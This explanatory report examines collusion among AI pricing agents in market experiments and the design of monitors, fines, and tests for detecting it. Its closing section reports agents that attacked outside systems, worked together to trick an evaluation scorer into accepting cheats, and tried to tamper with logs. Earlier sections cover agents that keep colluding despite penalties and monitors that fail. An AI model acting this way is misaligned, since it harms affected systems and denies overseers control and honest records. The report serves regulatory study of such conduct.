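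The Cournot experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Its ungoverned runs had a mean collusion tier of 3.10. Runs with two GPT-5 Mini firms averaged 2.93, and runs with two Grok-4 Fast firms averaged 3.20. Even if every run with two Gemini firms had received the top rating of 4, the three mixed pairings would have had to average at least 2.8 to produce the overall mean. Firms running on different companies' models therefore still divided the market.

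Coordination may have been easier in their task, because each Cournot firm had a cost advantage in one product and so had an obvious way to split the market without signals, whereas the Bertrand firms had to find a common price. But in Cahyono's task too, collusion resumed in 69 of 90 runs when the newcomer ran on a different company's model. Buying models from several suppliers seems to offer little protection if they are all language models with similar instructions. Pairing different kinds of algorithm looks more promising, although a regulator would struggle to require it and the evidence covers only one language model.

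### Why enforcement worked in one market and not the others

The three experiments with penalties differ in several ways at once.

| | Warden in a Bertrand market | Code-checking penalty | Enforcement in a Cournot market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A small language model | A fixed rule | A program with fixed thresholds |
| When a penalty follows | At the model's discretion | After every breach | After a warning, if the pattern persists |
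| Size | About 4% of profit | 10 of the 20 points earned | 35% to 100% of the round's profit |
| What agents learn | Probably only that profit is lower | A lower score, with or without a reason | Their status, the concern and how to recover |
| Memory | Market record | Full history | Market record and their own notes |

The most obvious explanation for the Warden's failure is that its fines were too small. They took at most about a quarter of the collusive gain, while even the lowest Cournot fine exceeded what a firm could gain from one round at the monopoly outcome. The Warden's instructions ruled out fines that large, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a strict language-model judge would achieve.

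The code-checking penalty followed every breach, so unpunished breaches cannot explain why it failed. It may have been too small, since colluding pairs kept about half their gain. The lack of an explanation may also have contributed, since the audit message greatly reduced collusion in GPT-6-Luna, though much less in the other two models.

A fixed program also gives firms a definite requirement to meet. In the Cournot market, a firm could follow the advice to diversify without knowing the competitive benchmark. In the Bertrand market, a firm would have to use fines that hardly varied with its price to work out how low a price the Warden required.

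The results also look closer when compared on the same measure. The large Cournot improvement is in market division, which the monitor targeted directly. Total profit in that experiment fell by 16%, compared with about 6% for the Warden's firms after fines. The ICML position paper says that firms kept profits above the competitive level in both experiments. That is true of its own firms but doubtful for the Cournot firms, which earned less than the competitive profit if their runs lasted about 30 rounds. They may have gained nothing from colluding, which would have made the market division easier to give up.

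Memory can strengthen or weaken a penalty's effect. An agent that remembers earlier fines and the reasons for them can learn from them, but Cahyono's agents also remembered that breaking the rule had been profitable.

Changing the agents can sometimes remove the gain from collusion without fines or monitoring. The Warden researchers recorded the small DeepSeek model's internal activations in rounds that led to more collusion and in rounds that led to less, then subtracted the difference while the model was reasoning about its price. The index fell to 0.013 ± 0.042 and the average price to 1.494. The method also worked with three firms, but less well when only some of them received the change. A regulator would therefore need nearly every firm to adopt it, although each firm would earn more if only the others had to.

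## Wrongful flags, attribution and the limits of detection

In a real market, most firms are probably honest, so even a fairly accurate monitor can fine more honest firms than colluders.

Suppose a platform has 1,000 firms, of which 20 collude. In an average round, its monitor flags 90% of the colluders and 5% of the honest firms. That makes 18 colluders and 49 honest firms, so only 27% of the 67 flags are correct.

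If each flag brings a fine of 75% of the round's profit, a colluder at the monopoly price pays 25.31 of its 33.75 profit, and an honest firm pays 16.73 of its 22.30. In total, honest firms pay about 820 and colluders about 456.

The fine still makes collusion a bad choice. A colluder keeps 10.97 per round on average, while an honest firm keeps 21.46. Colluders therefore keep less than undetected colluders, less than the honest firms beside them, and less than they would if they were honest. But an honest firm that is wrongly fined keeps only 5.58 in that round, less than the 8.44 a caught colluder keeps.

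The result depends heavily on the false positive rate. The table varies it and leaves everything else unchanged.

| False positive rate | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right | Right flags per wrong flag | Fines paid by honest firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 | 27% | 0.37 | 820 |
| 2% | 19.6 | 48% | 0.92 | 328 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 65% | 1.8 | 164 |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 95% | 18 | 16 |

Chassang and Ortner translate the standards of proof in American courts into rough odds of guilt. An ordinary civil case requires odds of at least 1 to 1, "clear and convincing evidence" about 2 to 1, and a criminal conviction about 10 to 1. A flag alone would meet these standards only if the false positive rate were below about 1.8%, 0.9% and 0.2% respectively.

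The table's figures are too favourable because a monitor that flags fewer honest firms usually catches fewer colluders too. The published probe recipe that Mohsin and Rahman tested caught only 6% of collusion attempts at a 1% false positive rate. If 2% of cases were collusive, about one in nine of its flags would be correct.

Successful deterrence makes the flags even less reliable. If the fine led all 20 colluders to stop, the monitor would flag 50 firms per round, all of them innocent. A court that punishes only when guilt is likely would then punish nobody, and collusion would become attractive again. Chassang and Ortner suggest that this may cause enforcement to alternate between strict and lenient periods.

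The effect of wrongful flags also depends on whether they keep falling on the same firms. If they fall at random, each honest firm loses only 0.84 per round on average. But some firms may always look suspicious because of their costs or products. If the monitor flags such a firm in every round whatever it does, the firm keeps 5.58 by being honest and 8.44 by colluding, so a fine meant to deter collusion leaves it with a reason to collude.

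### Why honest agents can look coordinated

In the worked example, suppose a supplier's price increase raises both firms' unit cost from 1 to 1.20. Two honest firms would both raise their prices from the old competitive level of 1.473 to the new one of 1.65, which is close to the 1.669 that the DeepSeek agents reached by colluding. A monitor that still assumed a cost of 1 would calculate a profit-gain index of 0.58, although each firm's true profit had fallen from 22.30 to about 20.

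A monitor can allow for such shocks if it can observe them. Hespanhol and Aswani's test does this by using data on outside shocks alongside prices, but the regulator has to know which shocks to record.

High prices can also arise without firms reacting to each other. Chassang and Ortner cite a 1971 result by the economist Peter Diamond. If customers have to spend a little time or money to check another seller, they will not leave over a small price difference. Each firm can then charge slightly more than the others, and every firm may end up at the monopoly price, however many firms there are. How often this happens in practice is still unclear.

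Agents acting for customers can also disrupt a market together, even when each one decides alone. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that all switch to the same insurer after a small price cut. If that insurer responds to the surge in demand by raising its price, the agents all leave for the next-cheapest insurer, which then raises its price too.

Reid and colleagues recommend monitoring for synchronised price moves as a sign of collusion and automatically suspending the agents involved. Their insurance example shows why synchronised behaviour is weak grounds for a fine. A short pause is easier to justify, because it limits the damage whether or not the agents are colluding and harms an innocent agent less than a fine would.

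Shared models are another source of correlation. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, tested 20 language models from 19 developers in a simulated auction. They deployed each model under three prompts and ran the resulting 60 agents for 200 rounds at each of five levels of randomness. They then removed the part of each bid that the item's visible features could explain and measured the correlation between what remained.

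Two agents based on the same model had an average correlation of 0.059 when the correction allowed for all six features (its second-strictest setting), and 0.053 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078) when it also allowed for interactions between features. Agents based on different models had a correlation of almost exactly zero. These results are for a fairly low level of randomness, and the correlation fell as the outputs became more random, although the paper is inconsistent about whether that trend is statistically significant.

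A correlation of 0.053 is too small for a monitor to have picked out any particular pair, because chance alone typically moves a pair's correlation by about 0.07 over 200 rounds. But when the correction allowed for only two of the six features, the average correlation was 0.110. A monitor that ignores some of the information both agents used can therefore greatly overstate how closely they are linked.

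Real bidders can be much more strongly correlated. Xu and colleagues examined 24 days of auctions for the right to build blocks on the Ethereum blockchain, with 77,684 bids from 39 bidders. To flag only 5% of ordinary pairs, a screen would need a correlation threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. A longer record does not lower this threshold, because the correlations reflect the market rather than sampling noise. Xu and colleagues treat the existing pairs as honest, so the threshold is too high if some were colluding.

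### What a test of one agent misses

A monitor could avoid these misleading correlations by examining each agent separately, but it would then miss some harmful coordination. Suppose two bidders each bid an amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and the seller receives the higher bid. If they bid independently, the seller receives 2/3 on average. If they always make the same bid, the seller receives 1/2 on average, a quarter less. Each bidder's bids follow the same distribution in both cases, so examining the bidders separately would not reveal the coordination.

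Xu and colleagues prove that a test of one bidder's history can't detect this kind of coordination if the shared part of the bids is independent from round to round. Such a test flags colluders and honest firms at the same rate, so it is no better than choosing firms at random. With a 5% false positive rate, it would flag 1 colluder and 49 honest firms in the 1,000-firm example.

A test that compares the two bidders can detect the link, but it must then distinguish collusion from correlations already present among honest bidders. Xu and colleagues estimate that five linked bidders could cost an Ethereum seller 4.6% to 10.6% of its revenue at correlation levels that a screen would have to tolerate.

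Two firms could also be linked because they unknowingly bought the same model. The seller would still lose money, but it would be hard to call either firm a colluder. Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators should count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to prove a conspiracy. Counting them seems a sensible way to find markets that need more competition, though it does not identify who should be fined.

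### Tests that honest firms should pass

A safe test is one that a competitive firm almost always passes once the record is long enough. Safe tests limit wrongful flags by allowing for every honest explanation the regulator considers plausible. In *Screening Adaptive Cartels*, Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022) also require that the test pass a competitive firm when the other firms are colluding.

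Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2023) developed tests of this kind for procurement auctions, in which the lowest bid wins the contract. One suspicious pattern is a lack of losing bids just above the winning bid. If no rival ever bids within 2% of the winner, the winner could raise its bids by 1.9% and still win every contract. A competitive firm would not keep passing up that profit. Ortner and colleagues report this pattern in Japanese procurement auctions.

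Too many close bids can also be suspicious. If firms know each other's costs and preparing a bid costs money, a firm has no honest reason to keep submitting bids it knows will narrowly lose. In Ortner and colleagues' model, a test for close bids makes every collusive arrangement unsustainable for some values of δ, the weight firms give to the future.

An ordinary screen can instead strengthen a cartel. Ortner and colleagues show this with a screen for sudden, lasting changes in the winning bid, which regulators often treat as a sign that a cartel has formed or broken up. Suppose two firms have no costs, the highest allowed bid is 1, and the discount factor δ is 0.4. If they share the contracts at that price, each earns an average of 0.5 per round, worth 0.83 in total today. Undercutting the other firm earns almost 1 immediately, so the cartel cannot last.

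Suppose the regulator announces that it will later fine both firms if the winning bid has dropped sharply. Undercutting would start a price war and trigger the fine. If the fine is large enough, neither firm undercuts and both keep the price high until the test, so the fine provides the threat they needed to sustain the cartel. A safe test avoids this because a firm that competes will pass it, whatever the other firm does.

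### What safe tests give up

A test that protects honest firms in this way misses collusion that looks like honest behaviour under some plausible set of costs. As a simplified illustration, suppose a regulator can fail the firms in the worked example only if no plausible cost would explain their price. Honest firms would charge the DeepSeek agents' price of 1.669 if their unit cost were 1.22, and the full cartel's price of 1.925 if it were 1.53. A regulator that can rule out only costs above 1.25 would therefore catch a full cartel but would have to pass the DeepSeek agents.

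Rare flags also deter collusion only weakly unless the fine is very large. Suppose a test catches 10% of colluders and never flags an honest firm. In the 1,000-firm example, it would flag two firms, both correctly. But with a fine of 75% of profit, a colluder would still keep 31.22 per round on average, more than the 22.30 it would earn by competing.

One solution is to use a broader screen only to decide whom to investigate. Suppose the regulator reviews all 67 flagged firms using separate evidence, and the review confirms 90% of the colluders and clears 90% of the honest firms. About 16 colluders and 5 honest firms would face fines, so 77% of the fines would fall on colluders. The honest firms would pay about 82 in total instead of 820. The calculation assumes the review doesn't repeat the screen's mistakes, and it leaves out the cost of the investigations, which Ortner and colleagues describe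 as highly disruptive.

The guarantee behind a safe test may also not carry over to AI agents. It covers firms that maximise their current profit, but language-model agents often fail to do this even when they are not colluding, as with the 80/5 split in the Cournot market. The test could therefore wrongly flag an agent for its mistakes.

A more tolerant test can miss collusion. Xu and colleagues considered audits that check whether an agent could have earned more by consistently changing its bids. Honest bidders whose bids show some unexplained variation also fall short of the best possible bids. In the simulations, an audit lenient enough to pass them also passed bidders whose variation was secretly linked. Xu and colleagues have not proved that this holds in general. Agents may also adapt to a monitor once they know how it works.

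### When helping each other is the purpose

Cooperative teams have no competitive benchmark, so the operator has to state an objective instead, such as the team score in *Colosseum*. Idowu and colleagues point out that even in markets, nobody may yet know what honest behaviour looks like in a new application of AI.

The operator also has to decide which private arrangements are acceptable. Two scheduling agents that privately resolve a clash may save everyone time or push a third person into a worse slot. Reid and colleagues recommend writing standards of conduct into the contract or platform rules, so that owners know in advance what their agents may do.

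Without a clear boundary, a penalty can discourage useful cooperation. Let p be the probability that the monitor flags collusion and q the probability that it flags honest cooperation. As before, a fine F deters collusion only if p × F is at least the collusive gain. In a simple model, it leaves honest cooperation worthwhile if

q × F ≤ the agent's benefit from cooperating

A fine can do both only if

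p ÷ q ≥ collusive gain ÷ benefit from cooperating

Suppose collusion gains an agent 2 points and honest cooperation gains it 1. If the monitor flags 90% of collusion and 20% of honest cooperation, any fine between about 2.2 and 5 points deters collusion while preserving cooperation. If it flags 50% and 30%, the fine must be at least 4 points to deter collusion but at most 3.3 to preserve cooperation, so no fine does both.

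Mohsin and Rahman's version of the AcMAS detector flagged 88% of colluders and 76% of agents that coordinated privately for honest reasons. With that detector, a fine could deter collusion without also deterring honest coordination only if the gain from collusion was at most 1.16 times the benefit from honest coordination.

When a fine deters legitimate cooperation, the team may lose more than the agent does. If an agent earns 1 point for warning a teammate about a mistake and the warning saves the team 10, a fine that stops such warnings makes the team lose ten times as much as the agent. Idowu and colleagues warn that strict penalties could make agents so cautious that they stop cooperating in legitimate ways.

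A pattern of reward and punishment can be useful, even though economists usually treat it as the mark of collusion. Chassang and Ortner cite models in which a buyer purchases repeatedly from the same group of sellers and the pattern raises the quality of what they supply. A monitor that checked only for retaliation would flag this arrangement too.

### Which agent to penalise

A test can show that some group colluded without identifying the group, as Rose and colleagues note. Suppose five sellers each earn 20 when all are honest, and two of them collude and gain 5 each. The monitor can tell that a pair colluded, but not which of the ten possible pairs.

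The operator could fine all five sellers 6 each. Each colluder would keep 19, less than the 20 it would earn if everyone were honest, so the fine would remove the reason to collude. But the three honest sellers would keep only 14 each and pay 18 of the 30 collected in fines. Each colluder would still keep 5 more than each honest seller, however large the fine was.

Fining one seller at random would produce the same average result, with a 60% chance that the seller was honest. A group penalty makes more sense if the other members could have noticed and stopped the collusion. Otherwise it punishes agents for sharing a market with colluders.

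Better records can narrow the search, but each company can usually log only what its own agents do, and it may be impossible to combine the logs. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared log that reveals any tampering, in which each company signs the entries for its own agents. They point out that a signature shows only that the company stands by a record, not that the record is true.

Idowu and colleagues add that it is extremely hard to trace collusion to particular parts of a neural network or episodes of its training. The operator may be able to fine an agent knowing only that it colluded, but needs to know more about the cause to retrain it to stop.

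### Copies, restarts and multiple identities

A penalty that depends on an agent's record works only if the record stays with the agent. Idowu and colleagues note that an owner can copy an agent, change it slightly or restart it at almost no cost. In their example, a developer replaces a penalised "Model A" with a "Model A.1" whose parameters differ by 1%. Nobody has settled how much an agent must change before it counts as a new one.

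In the Cournot experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, fines escalate for repeat offences, so an agent that returned under a new identity after each fine would always pay the lowest rate, 35% of profit. In the worked example, a fine at that rate deters a full cartel only if detection is almost certain.

The obvious remedy is to attach an agent's record to its owner. Reid and colleagues recommend an identity system that links every agent to a verifiable owner. A platform could also require a deposit from each new agent so that starting again is never free, though this would make entry harder for honest newcomers.

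Separate identities also distort measures of competition. In Xu and colleagues' Ethereum data, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators. Grouping the identities by operator raised the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, by 247.5%. Operating under several names is legal in that market, and identities with a common operator can behave much like conspirators.

An owner may restart an agent to stop it colluding, and not just to escape a penalty. In Cahyono's code-checking task, wiping both agents' memories ended their collusion whenever the reward for it had also stopped. If a bad record followed an agent permanently, its owner would have less reason to fix it this way. A platform could keep the owner's record while giving credit for a change that was shown to work.

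### Who bears the fine

An operator can fine an AI agent by subtracting points from the signal it learns from or by taking money from its owner. If the operator only subtracts points, the owner of a colluding agent in the worked example still keeps the full 33.75 per round. If the operator only takes money, the agent may go on colluding until the owner changes its instructions, training or measure of success.

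Idowu and colleagues warn that sanctions could unfairly penalise organisations for behaviour they never programmed. But Reid and colleagues point out that the organisation usually benefits from its agent's collusion, while customers bear the cost. It therefore seems reasonable to make the organisation give back the gain even if it did not intend the collusion. A larger penalty is easier to justify if the organisation ignored warnings or gave the agent instructions that encouraged collusion.

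Cartel law sometimes punishes individuals as well as companies. Idowu and colleagues describe an Australian case in which a court fined two waste companies AU$30 million and AU$3.5 million for agreeing to raise prices. The court also fined their former chief executives and banned them from managing companies for five years. The closest counterpart for AI agents would be to penalise the people who chose to deploy them, but tacit collusion by a learning algorithm may leave no similar evidence of a personal decision.

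The company that supplied the model may also be responsible. If two firms unknowingly use the same model and their bids become linked, the supplier determines how strong the link is. Xu and colleagues note that the resulting gain could go to a third party while both firms bid in good faith. Fining the firms would then punish them for coordination they neither planned nor profited from.

### Coordination without earnings

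Some cases involve no financial gain to take back, such as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the attack happened during internal cybersecurity evaluations and that the agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorised communication. Over several days they worked together to trick the evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats, and they tried to tamper with logs.

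These agents were pursuing a score and had no earnings to fine. An operator could refuse to credit the scores and close the channel, but by then the outside systems would already have been damaged. A fine on OpenAI would have given the company an incentive to isolate its agents more securely.
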